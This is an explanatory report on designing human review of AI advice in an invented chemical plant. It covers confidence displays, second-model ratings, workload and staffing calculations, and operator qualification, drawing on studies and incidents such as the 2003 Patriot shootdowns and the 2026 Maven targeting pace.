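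People respond to confidence figures even when the figures are unrelated to whether the AI is right, as they were in the fact-checking experiment. Participants there accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students a heatmap of what the AI had looked at, followed by its diagnosis with a percentage. This feedback generally improved diagnostic accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when a confidence figure should be most useful.

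A system can also express uncertainty by listing alternatives. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it answered incorrectly. Showing two options may also make it harder for people to think of a third.

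Before displaying confidence figures, the plant can log them for a few months and compare them with outcomes. If type B advice below 60% confidence is wrong much more often than the rest, engineers can look at that advice first. If not, the plant should not display the figures.

### A second model's opinion

A plant could ask other models to rate the aid's advice instead of asking the aid how confident it is. The best evidence for this comes from a June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. Their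 diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The colour of the traffic light depended on three models' average confidence in the advice. According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the models rating the advice had also given it. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three models were 100% confident, and orange in between. The average could hide a low rating. If the usual accuracy were 75%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 40% would average 80% and give an orange light, even though one model had rated the advice as probably wrong.

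The result is encouraging, but a plant could easily expect too much from it. The trial tested both cues together, so the gain might have come mostly from the accuracy figure. The errors were also inserted deliberately, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. Finally, half of the advice was wrong. At that error rate the break-even ratio for overrides is only 1, compared with 4.9 for type C advice, so a cue that helped these physicians could still lower accuracy in the control room.

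Suppose the plant adds a light that turns red for 60% of the aid's wrong type C recommendations and 15% of its correct ones. Out of 100 recommendations, the light is red for about 10 of the 17 wrong ones and 12 of the 83 correct ones. An operator who overrode the aid at every red light would make matters slightly worse, because they would reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones. A red light could still justify a more cautious version of the action, such as a smaller first cut, if that is safe.

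The green light is the greater danger when both models make the same mistake. In the example, about 9% of the recommendations with a green light are wrong. If the second model shares the aid's mistake in half of the cases it would otherwise have caught, that rises to about 14%, close to the 17% for type C advice with no light. The operator sees the same green light in both cases. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, and the used-car experiment suggests that people will treat the models' agreement as confirmation.

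The quiz players were also vulnerable to this. They switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

### Asking the operator to judge first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The simplest version hides the recommendation until the operator has entered a judgement. If the two differ, the operator knows that at least one is wrong and that a check is worthwhile. If they agree, the operator reached the same judgement without the aid's influence, although both may have relied on the same faulty sensor.

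The quiz teams made a first judgement before seeing the AI answers. They were right 43% of the time at first and 82% afterwards, and they kept 98% of their initially correct answers. No group saw the AI answers straight away, so these figures don't show how much the first judgement contributed.

A first judgement can also make people reluctant to change their minds. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the two AI systems agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. In the results Campagner and colleagues compiled, most clinicians who started with a wrong judgement kept it, even though no AI system agreed with them.

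This takes as long as doing the task itself, which rules it out for type C. A quicker alternative is to ask the user a question about the advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks, some of which contained errors. Some people were prompted to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and others to consider what would happen if an important step changed. People who had the assumptions prompt accepted fewer flawed plans than people who had the what-if prompt, but not significantly fewer than people who had no prompt. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that people with the assumptions prompt were less accurate than people with no prompt. None of the prompts measurably increased the overall effort that people reported. The evidence for such questions is therefore too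 weak to justify including one with every recommendation.

Earlier experiments found stronger benefits from cognitive forcing, but Ghosh and colleagues report that the versions that reduced overreliance most were often the most frustrating to use. In a control room, frustrated operators may enter anything just to see the recommendation.

### Warnings

A general warning such as "This system can make mistakes" doesn't help an operator identify which advice is wrong. It takes a second or two to read, and operators will probably stop reading it after a few shifts. Among the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the standard ChatGPT warning made no difference to how medical students responded to diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not protect them from specific false statements.

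*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a trial in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The trial compared three ways of changing the advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting the parts the model was uncertain about, and giving an argument that implied the answer without stating it. In the estimation task, the disclaimer and the highlighting made people less likely to adopt the model's number outright. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also became less willing to take good advice.

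A warning is more useful if it applies to some recommendations and not others, and it should appear only when it applies. For example, "The temperature sensor was replaced yesterday, so do not cut the feed on this advice alone" alerts the operator that an exception in the rules applies. The software can produce such a warning from the maintenance log, without input from the aid.

### What to show for types A, B and C

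For the invented plant, these results suggest a different screen for each type of advice.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reading from the second sensor | Several days of raw temperature and flow data | Reactor temperature and the heat-balance result |
| Reasons | One line naming the instruments | In full, after the engineer's own diagnosis | None during the alarm, but saved for review |
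| Confidence figure | None | Only to decide what engineers look at first, if the log supports it | None |
| Second model | None | None | None |
| First judgement | No | Yes, by the engineer | No |
| Warning | If both sensors share a pipe | If data are missing or corrected | If a listed exception applies |

For type A, showing the second reading provides nearly all the benefit, as long as the reading comes straight from the instrument. If having it on the screen cuts the check from three minutes to 20 seconds, checking all 24 recommendations takes eight minutes of a shift instead of 72. The loss at which a check pays for itself, counting the cost of false overrides, falls from about €500 to about €250. It doesn't fall further because operators can still misread a sensor.

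A first judgement is practical only for type B, because the engineer usually has days. The engineer should see the raw data and record a diagnosis before opening the aid's. If the two diagnoses differ, the aid's reasons can point to data the engineer missed. The engineer should recheck those data rather than decide by how well the reasons are written.

For type C, the screen should show the action from the rulebook, such as "cut the feed by one third", with the temperature and any applicable exception beside it. It should show the heat-balance result only if that arrives in time. An explanation would take up part of the minute or two available and would probably make the operator more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was right. The rule already requires the operator to follow the advice, so if the plant wants operators to follow type C advice less often, it should change the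 rule.

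## Planning workload and staffing

An operator using an AI aid can face three kinds of load. Watching an aid that is seldom wrong takes little effort, but staying attentive is hard. Reviewing a stream of recommendations can fill the whole shift. Taking over suddenly, when the aid fails or the plant gets into trouble, briefly demands more than one person can do. Average workload over a shift can look comfortable even if the operator is bored for eleven hours and overwhelmed for one.

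In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors specialists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), say this pattern of low engagement and sudden spikes in demand already occurs in nuclear plants. They expect it to be more pronounced in advanced reactors, where operators will mostly supervise automation.

### Watching for rare errors

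*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth measured its decline by having people watch a dial for two hours. The pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did slightly worse after that. Psychologists still disagree about whether people miss more because sustained attention is tiring or because their attention drifts when they have too little to do.

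Even a rested operator is more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and require stronger evidence before they report a find.

In the invented plant, 2% of type A recommendations are wrong, which is close to the rarest condition in that experiment. The 30% miss rate may not carry over, because comparing two level readings is easier than searching a picture. If it did, the check would catch 70% of the errors instead of the 90% assumed earlier, and the break-even loss would rise from about €280 to about €360, before counting false overrides. A more accurate aid would make the remaining errors rarer and therefore even easier to miss.

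Automation can reduce workload and vigilance at the same time. In the aviation research that Stein reviews, more automation improved flight performance and reduced mental workload, but pilots also paid less attention to their main instruments. A plant that measured only workload would count such a result as a success and miss the drop in attention.

### The staffing sum

The load from reviewing is easier to calculate. If one person with a process engineer's training does all the checks for types A and B, 24 type A checks at 3 minutes each and 12 type B checks at 20 minutes each take 312 of the 720 minutes in a shift, or 43%. Type B accounts for a third of the checks but more than three quarters of the time. If the number of recommendations doubles, checking takes 624 minutes, or 87% of the shift.

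That still seems to leave some slack, but recommendations do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the check times vary exponentially (many short ones and a few long ones), queueing theory gives the average time a recommendation waits before anyone starts to check it:

mean wait = average check time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The average check takes 8.67 minutes. At the normal volume, *u* is 0.433 and the mean wait is about 7 minutes. At double the volume, *u* is 0.867 and the mean wait is about 56 minutes. Twice the work produces eight times the wait.

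The 56 minutes is a rough figure. It would be 52 if every check took exactly 3 or 20 minutes, and about 105 if the times for type A and type B checks each followed an exponential distribution with its own average. It is also a long-run average, which assumes that each shift starts with the backlog left by the previous one. For a shift that starts with an empty queue, the figure will be lower for some hours.

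Most type A and B recommendations can wait an hour, but a few can't. If a type A recommendation needs a decision within 30 minutes, the reviewer must start the three-minute check within 27. Under the same formula's assumptions, the reviewer starts too late in about 7% of cases at the normal volume and 57% at double that volume. Recommendations whose check starts too late become type C in practice.

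The sum also leaves out the reviewer's other work. If logs, phone calls and routine looks at the displays take 30% of the shift, the reviewer is busy 73% of the time at the normal volume. At double the volume the total is 117%, so the backlog grows without limit.

### How busy is too busy

Researchers studying people who supervise several drones have reported that performance suffers when operators are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In the 1970s, air traffic control researchers found that delays rose rapidly when busy time was between 65% and 75%. By these limits, the reviewer can comfortably handle the normal volume of checks with no other duties, is slightly overloaded when other duties are included, and is far over the limit at double the volume.

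The upper limit is plausible but not sharp. The air traffic result came from a queueing model, so it partly restates the formula above, in which the wait rises from 2.3 average check times at 70% busy to nine at 90%, with no abrupt change at 70%. The lower limit has even weaker support. In an experiment with long, quiet drone missions, performance did not necessarily decline when workload was low.

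Real waits are probably longer than the formula predicts, because it assumes that the reviewer starts the next check immediately. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, ran a simulation with 74 participants and found that the busier operators were, the longer they took to notice that a vehicle needed attention. Adding this effect to the model made its predictions more accurate.

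Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that accounting for the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even under *management by exception*, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects, the predicted number fell by 36%.

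A workload limit from one job also does not transfer easily to another. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports estimates of between 2 and 12 for the number of automated vehicles one person can supervise, and criticises earlier studies for mixing monitoring with intervening. Its own experiment tested only monitoring, with 24 people watching between three and nine simulated vehicles. In TransportXtra's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor*, the researchers put the workable number at five. That figure is of little use for estimating how many heat exchangers an engineer can analyse.

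A plant could reasonably require a simulator test of its staffing once operators are busy 70% of the time, including time spent on other duties. A lower figure does not prove that staffing is adequate.

### Remedies for an overloaded reviewer

The table compares several remedies at double the volume and leaves out other duties. Its waits are based on type A checks taking exactly 3 minutes and type B checks exactly 20, which gives a wait of 52 minutes before any remedy.

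| Remedy | Mean wait | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 minutes | |
| Cap the work at 70% of the shift by leaving out six type B checks | 18 minutes | The next shift has to do them instead |
| Check type A first | 9 minutes for A, 65 for B | A type B recommendation is urgent |
| Show the second sensor's reading beside type A advice | 21 minutes | Operators approve without reading it |
| Add a reviewer who takes the next check in the queue | About 2 minutes | Both reviewers check everything, or only one can do type B |
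| Rotate people between tasks | 52 minutes | The problem is too much work, not boredom |
| Allow more time for decisions | 52 minutes | The process can't wait, or the work exceeds 100% of the shift |

Anyone who sets a cap must also decide which checks to drop. Getting from 87% down to 70% means removing 120 minutes, which is either six type B checks or 40 type A checks. If checks catch 90% of errors, dropping the type B checks lets through about 0.38 more errors per shift, and dropping the type A checks about 0.72. Type A checks find roughly twice as many errors per minute, so they should take priority unless a type B error would do more than about twice as much harm. If the aid stops issuing recommendations when the list is full, checks are dropped without regard to the harm a missed error would do.

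A second reviewer gives the largest improvement, but only if the two divide the work. If both check every recommendation, each is still busy 87% of the time. They may catch more errors, or each may relax and rely on the other, like the three reviewers in the earlier example. If the second reviewer can only do type A checks, type B recommendations still wait about 20 minutes. The plant also has to keep the second reviewer free, because an engineer who is also on call for two other units adds less than one full reviewer.

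Rotating operators helps with monitoring because each person's turn ends before their attention has declined much. It doesn't reduce the work in a full queue, and each handover takes time while the next person learns the current state of the plant. On a night shift with two people, there may be nobody to rotate with.

Extending deadlines means fewer decisions start too late, although the queue stays as long. If the type A recommendation above needed a decision within two hours instead of 30 minutes, the share that started too late at double the volume would fall from 57% to about 14%. To allow two hours, the plant might need a larger buffer tank or a slower process, which an operations manager may refuse to pay for.

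### Letting the aid do less

Another remedy is to have the automation do less, so that the operator stays involved. Researchers commonly divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The *degree of automation* is higher if a machine covers later stages or does more within a stage. For example, a statement that a heat exchanger is clogging is analysis, while an instruction to cut the reactor feed is a choice of action.

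A meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared performance at different degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and are positive when a measure tends to rise with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
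| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation therefore improved performance while it worked but made performance worse when it stopped working. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, calls this the lumberjack analogy, because a taller tree falls harder. The reduction in workload was much less certain than the gain in performance. Of 12 experiments that asked people to rate their workload, six found that it fell with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it rose. The average effect just missed statistical significance.

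The pattern was stronger in the experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing or carrying out actions, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that people take over better if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, both from Berlin, so a threshold between diagnosis and action is a promising hypothesis but not established.

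The meta-analysis has other limits. It ranked conditions by whether differences were statistically significant, so it does not show how large the effects were. Most participants were students. It studied complete loss of the automation, which is a different problem from a single wrong recommendation on a working screen. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably.

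For type C, an aid that did less would show "temperature is rising faster than the feed explains" instead of "cut the feed by one third". The operator would practise choosing a response, but choosing would use some of the minute or two available. Under the rule for this advice, the operator already has to follow it, so the change would probably do more harm than good. For type B, there is time for the engineer to choose the repair, so the plant can limit the aid to diagnosis.

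Wickens warns that lowering the degree of automation reduces the harm from failures but also gives up some of automation's benefits. He is more hopeful about transparency, which includes explaining in training how an aid can fail and displaying the raw data it used. Of 15 studies in a review he cites, 12 found that transparency reduced the harm from automation failures and none found an increase. He adds that displays must stay simple, because complex ones add to the workload they are meant to reduce.

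### Tired operators

Another Berlin experiment with the simulated life-support system tested whether more automation helps on night shifts. Thirty-two engineering students worked one session during the day and one from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and the other half had one that also carried out the repair steps once they confirmed its diagnosis.

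The tired students were more careful with both aids. They spent 22.7 seconds checking each diagnosis, compared with 19.6 during the day, and opened 97% of the readings they needed instead of 92%. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 7 of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, but only 1 of the 16 who saw it at night did.

Among the daytime students, the seven who followed the wrong diagnosis checked less and less as the session went on. They opened about 76% of the necessary readings on average, but only 62% for the wrong diagnosis. The other nine stayed careful throughout and opened every necessary reading for that diagnosis. In the earlier Berlin experiments, many of the students who were misled had looked at every reading. A plant may therefore have to deal both with operators who skip checks and with operators who check without paying attention.

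When students took extra care at night, they rated the work as more effortful and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Students whose aid carried out repairs maintained their speed at night better at first, but they had more difficulty when the aid was switched off and they had to manage faults by hand.

This result does not justify relying on tired operators. The students were paid volunteers on a single night who knew they were sleepy, and the researchers suggest that people may check more to stay awake only if they have little else to do. An engineer who is busy 87% of the time has no time for that. The result is still evidence against the assumption that fatigue automatically makes people accept whatever an aid recommends. It also suggests that the plant should plan for a takeover at 5 a.m., when losing a highly automated aid would do the most harm.

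### Staffing for a sudden takeover

The average load is almost no help in judging whether a crew can handle an upset. Suppose a failure in the cooling-water supply produces eight type A and two type B recommendations, all of which need a decision within 15 minutes. Checking them takes 8 × 3 + 2 × 20 = 64 minutes of work. Finishing in time would take at least five people, and two people would have to split each type B check because it takes one person longer than 15 minutes. Yet over the whole shift, these checks add less than 9% to the reviewer's workload.

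No plant keeps five spare engineers to check recommendations that arrive together. A plant can instead replay recorded upsets, count how many recommendations arrive at once, and decide which few the crew will check and which will go straight to the fallback. The crew needs this list in writing, because under a time limit Shaw and Nave's participants became much worse at finding the right answer, even after rejecting a wrong one. Keeping the skills to take over is a separate problem from having enough people.

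Nuclear designers now want one crew to run several reactors remotely, which could turn one upset into several. Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues point out in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* that research on remote air traffic control and shipping found that people responsible for several locations at once had significant difficulties. They call the workload of remote reactor operators an open question. Operators may also confuse one unit with another, or lose information when control passes between a remote centre and a local control room.

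The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists an NRC report on remote operation, published in April 2026, and another on autonomous operation, published in May. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the April report identifies the main human factors difficulties so that the NRC can write guidance. The May report defines "autonomous" and considers how greater autonomy affects the need for guidance. A related survey, Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, leaves it to later work to determine whether existing guidance is adequate. This research programme has not yet produced an approved number of reactors per operator.

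The regulator's approach to staffing is nonetheless changing in a useful direction. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists alternatives to the fixed minimum staffing rules and ways to validate a proposed staffing level among the issues the agency expects to handle. Validating a staffing level means running realistic normal and abnormal scenarios and showing that workload and performance stay within acceptable limits. New US rules also distinguish reactors that can handle accidents without operator action from those that need it.

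Morrow and Hughes Green note that a highly autonomous system poses different problems when operators may have to intervene in unforeseen conditions than when they can only shut it down. If the chemical plant's separate safety system can stop the reactor without help, the operator has little to do in a takeover, and the plant can staff for that. If the operator must diagnose the fault and rescue the reactor, a low average workload does not justify a smaller crew.

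### Measuring workload

Plants usually measure workload by asking people. The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. It is cheap and covers more than how long people were busy. But people normally fill it in afterwards, so a moderate rating for an hour can hide ten frantic minutes. An operator may also report low workload because they now check the AI's recommendations only superficially.

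A *secondary task* measures spare capacity. In the Berlin sleep experiment, students had to click an icon whenever it appeared. At night they diagnosed most faults as accurately as during the day but clicked more slowly, which showed extra effort that diagnostic accuracy alone would have missed. However, the extra task adds to the load it is meant to measure, and people can neglect it because they reasonably judge it unimportant. In a real control room, response times to routine messages could be used instead.

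Physiological signs of workload include heart activity, electrical activity in the brain and blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They can track changes from minute to minute without the operator having to answer questions. But they also respond to movement, caffeine and anxiety, and measuring them requires equipment that few operators would wear every day. A raised heart rate doesn't show whether the operator is checking a recommendation carefully or worrying about it.

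*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes two simulator studies of people working through emergency procedures at a nuclear plant. The studies compared automation that waited for the operator's consent with automation that acted unless the operator objected, known as management by exception. Management by exception did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it made people feel more hurried, particularly on simpler tasks, perhaps because they had to object in time. Physiological measures picked up some effects that participants' ratings missed.

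To decide on staffing, the invented plant could combine a short workload rating every half hour, response times to routine messages and the length of the queue. Only the queue length needs no judgement from the operator, and the software already records it. None of these measures shows whether the checks find errors, so a crew with a comfortable workload could still be failing to catch wrong advice.

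### Whether AI lightens the work

Evidence from real workplaces on whether AI reduces workload is mixed. The result seems to depend on whether the AI removes work or produces more of it for people to review. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, with more than 100,000 women, the hospital let AI sort mammograms by risk so that most needed only one radiologist instead of two. The researchers reported in 2025 that this cut the number of readings by 44%. Workload may have fallen by less than that if the remaining readings are harder on average.

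AI can also add to people's workload if it speeds up production but they must still approve the results. A Straits Times column mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company in which a surge in productivity came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. The column also reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. If AI doubles the number of changes those colleagues produce, the senior engineers have twice as many to review. Findings from driving are also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found a poor level of mental workload with partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

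The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 shows how much faster an AI system can produce output than people can review it. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A 20-minute review of each target would have taken about 333 hours of work. This would have required 14 people reviewing nonstop at any one time, or 20 if each was busy 70% of the time. Each of these posts would have needed more than one person to cover 24 hours.

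The pace alone does not show that the reviews were poor, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have examined some targets long before the strikes. Judging the process would require knowing how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent on each one and how often they rejected one.

The cause of the worst reported case, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, is also disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had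 played in the strike. Even if a person approved the strike, they would have had difficulty discovering any outdated intelligence without time to look for newer evidence.

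## Deciding who is qualified to act on the advice

The staffing calculation was based on a reviewer with a process engineer's training, but the plant still has to decide who may do each kind of check. *Qualification* is formal proof that a person has the competence and authority to do a defined job. It covers only the job as defined, so a certificate for running the reactor does not show that its holder can tell when advice about the reactor is wrong.

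### Qualified crews and an error nobody taught

The American Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were formally qualified. Patriot is an air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. On the night of 22 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes the crew as fully trained. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

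Tests had already shown that Patriot's software made this kind of mistake. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by an Army psychologist, found that this information never reached operator training. The Army assessed crews on routine drills, so a pass showed only that they had mastered those drills. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

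In the second incident, radar interference made the software report a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

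Training was only one cause. The Ministry of Defence lists eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, including a fault in the aircraft's identification equipment and classification criteria that were far too broad. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on software development and argues that Army users and the software contractors were badly out of touch with each other. Both accounts can be right. Better training would not have fixed the software, but a crew who knew that it misclassified aircraft as missiles would have had reason to hesitate.

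Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war (82%) hit real ballistic missiles. That is close to the invented aid's 83% on type C, though 11 cases are too few for a reliable estimate. A crew could easily have gone through the war without seeing the system make a mistake.

### Defining the job

Nuclear plants define jobs using the *systematic approach to training*. Analysts list the tasks in a job, identify the knowledge and skills each task requires, and set a standard for passing. The organisation then authorises the people who pass, and revises the scheme after seeing how they perform at work. US regulations require nuclear plants to train several categories of staff this way.

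Starting from the tasks matters because a plant that starts from an existing course will tend to test whatever the course covers. An analysis of the Patriot operator's job would have listed the task of deciding whether the software had misclassified a friendly aircraft. Testing crews on that task would probably have shown that they had never learned it.

The invented plant might fill in the steps like this.

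| Step | Type B, process engineer | Type C, shift operator |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the tasks | Diagnose the exchanger from raw data, compare the aid's diagnosis, choose a repair | Look for a listed exception, then cut the feed by one third or use the fallback |
| Derive knowledge and skills | Heat transfer, other causes of the same symptoms, faults the aid tends to miss | Reactor behaviour, the exceptions, the written procedure |
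| Set the pass standard | Find at least 8 of 10 wrong diagnoses and reject at most 1 of 20 correct ones | Take the prescribed action in all 12 simulator scenarios, within a minute each |
| Authorise | The operations manager signs for named exchangers | The operations manager signs for this reactor |
| Review | Compare decisions with what maintenance finds inside the exchangers | Replay every feed cut and every refusal |

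The pass standards differ because an engineer can check whether type B advice is wrong, while an operator cannot check type C advice. Failing an operator for following a wrong recommendation to cut the feed would be unfair, since the plant's rule requires operators to follow it. The type C scenarios therefore test whether the operator applies the rule. Some contain ordinary advice to cut the feed, some contain advice to raise it, and some involve an exception, such as a temperature sensor replaced the day before.

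The type B test should include correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. The limit on false overrides is based on the break-even ratio, which is about 13 for type B. An engineer who corrects 80% of the wrong diagnoses can reject at most about 6% of the correct ones without lowering accuracy.

Some weak candidates will pass a short test. Suppose one engineer catches 60% of wrong diagnoses and another catches 90%, and both reject 1% of correct ones. The weaker engineer passes this 30-case test about 16% of the time and the stronger one about 91%. With 60 cases in the same proportions, their chances of passing are about 5% and 95%. But at 20 minutes per case, the longer test takes 20 hours instead of 10.

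A third of the diagnoses in the test are wrong, compared with 7% in normal work, so candidates will be more alert to errors than they would be on shift. A pass shows that an engineer can do the analysis, but not how often they will do it well in routine work.

### What a qualified operator needs

The task analysis leads to six requirements:

- Operators must know the process well enough to work without the aid. An engineer who cannot diagnose a clogged exchanger from raw data cannot check somebody else's diagnosis either.
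- They must know the aid's recorded failures and limits, for example that it errs more often during start-up or has never seen data from the new catalyst.
- They need enough probability to use its accuracy figures. All four type C recommendations in a shift are right about 47% of the time, so a shift without errors is hardly any evidence that the aid has improved.
- They must know the checking procedure, including which readings are independent of the aid.
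- They must be able to carry out the fallback in the time available.
- They need the authority to refuse advice. The employer has to grant this, but operators must also know that they have it and when to use it.

If training time is short, the evidence favours knowledge of the process and of the particular aid over general knowledge of AI. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and descriptions of one system's failures looked more promising than general warnings about AI. An AI-literacy course did not stop wrong suggestions from misleading physicians.

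None of these studies compared training in the domain with training in AI. Experience is also not the same as training, because the people who stay in a profession may differ from those who leave. Putting domain training first is therefore reasonable, but not an established result. Somebody at the plant still needs to know a good deal about AI, for example to judge whether the supplier's test cases were representative, but that can be one engineer rather than every operator.

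### A sample authorisation

A qualification should state what its holder may do, under what conditions and until when. For types B and C, the plant might write this:

> Under a type B authorisation, the holder, a process engineer, may accept or reject the aid's diagnoses of heat exchangers 1 to 6. The holder records their own diagnosis from raw data before opening the aid's. The shift supervisor gives the holder 20 uninterrupted minutes for each check. If the decision cannot wait that long, the holder uses the fallback. Under a type C authorisation, the holder, a shift operator, may follow advice to cut the feed to reactor 1 without checking it. The holder cuts the feed by one third, watches the temperature and then decides on the rest. If a listed exception applies, or if the aid recommends raising the feed, the holder disregards the advice and follows the written procedure. Under both types,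 the holder may stop using the aid at any time and explain afterwards. A refusal that follows these rules does not count against the holder, even if the advice was right. Each authorisation covers the current version of the aid and any later version the plant has tested and approved. It lapses after 12 months, or after three months away from the job. The holder is responsible for applying the rules, and the operations manager is responsible for their content.

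A person can have either half without the other. For example, a process engineer who is excellent at type B may never have cut the feed to a reactor in under a minute.

### How narrow the authorisation should be

The sample covers one system. A plant could also accept a general certificate in AI, or authorise people for a single version of the model.

| Proof | What it shows | When it goes out of date | Main weakness |
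|---|---|---|---|
| General AI certificate | The holder understands how such systems work and fail | Slowly | It does not show that the holder can check this aid or run this process |
| Authorisation for one system | The holder can check this aid's advice and use the fallback | When the aid's errors or the process change | An update may change the errors without anyone noticing |
| Authorisation for one version | The holder can handle the errors of this version | At every update | Frequent retesting is expensive and may shrink to a signature |

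If the supplier updates the model every month, authorising engineers for each version would take each of them 12 tests of 10 hours, or 120 hours a year, which no plant would keep up. Authorising them for the system is more practical, provided that the plant first runs each new version on recorded cases and compares its mistakes with those of the old one. This comparison is needed because two versions that are both right 93% of the time can still fail on different exchangers.

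Somebody then has to decide whether a change is big enough to require requalification, and the cost can influence that decision. For example, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) write in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that the Boeing 737 MAX's new engine position changed how the aircraft flew, which should have meant substantial new training for pilots. Boeing instead programmed the flight-control software to make it fly like an older 737, and so could sell it as an update. At the plant, the manager whose budget pays for retesting should therefore not be the only person who decides whether an update is minor.

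The plant can list most of the triggers in advance.

| Trigger | What the holder has to do |
|---|---|
| A new version makes different mistakes on recorded cases | Pass a test on the kinds of case that changed |
| A new version makes the same mistakes | Read a note about the update |
| The plant changes the catalyst, a raw material or a sensor | Use the fallback until engineers have measured accuracy again, then learn the new rule |
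| The screen or the checking procedure changes | Complete a simulator session with the new version |
| The holder has been away for three months | Work supervised shifts and repeat the type C scenarios |
| The holder misses an error or breaks a rule | Repeat the task, once the plant has ruled out a bad rule or too little time |
| Twelve months have passed | Take the full test |

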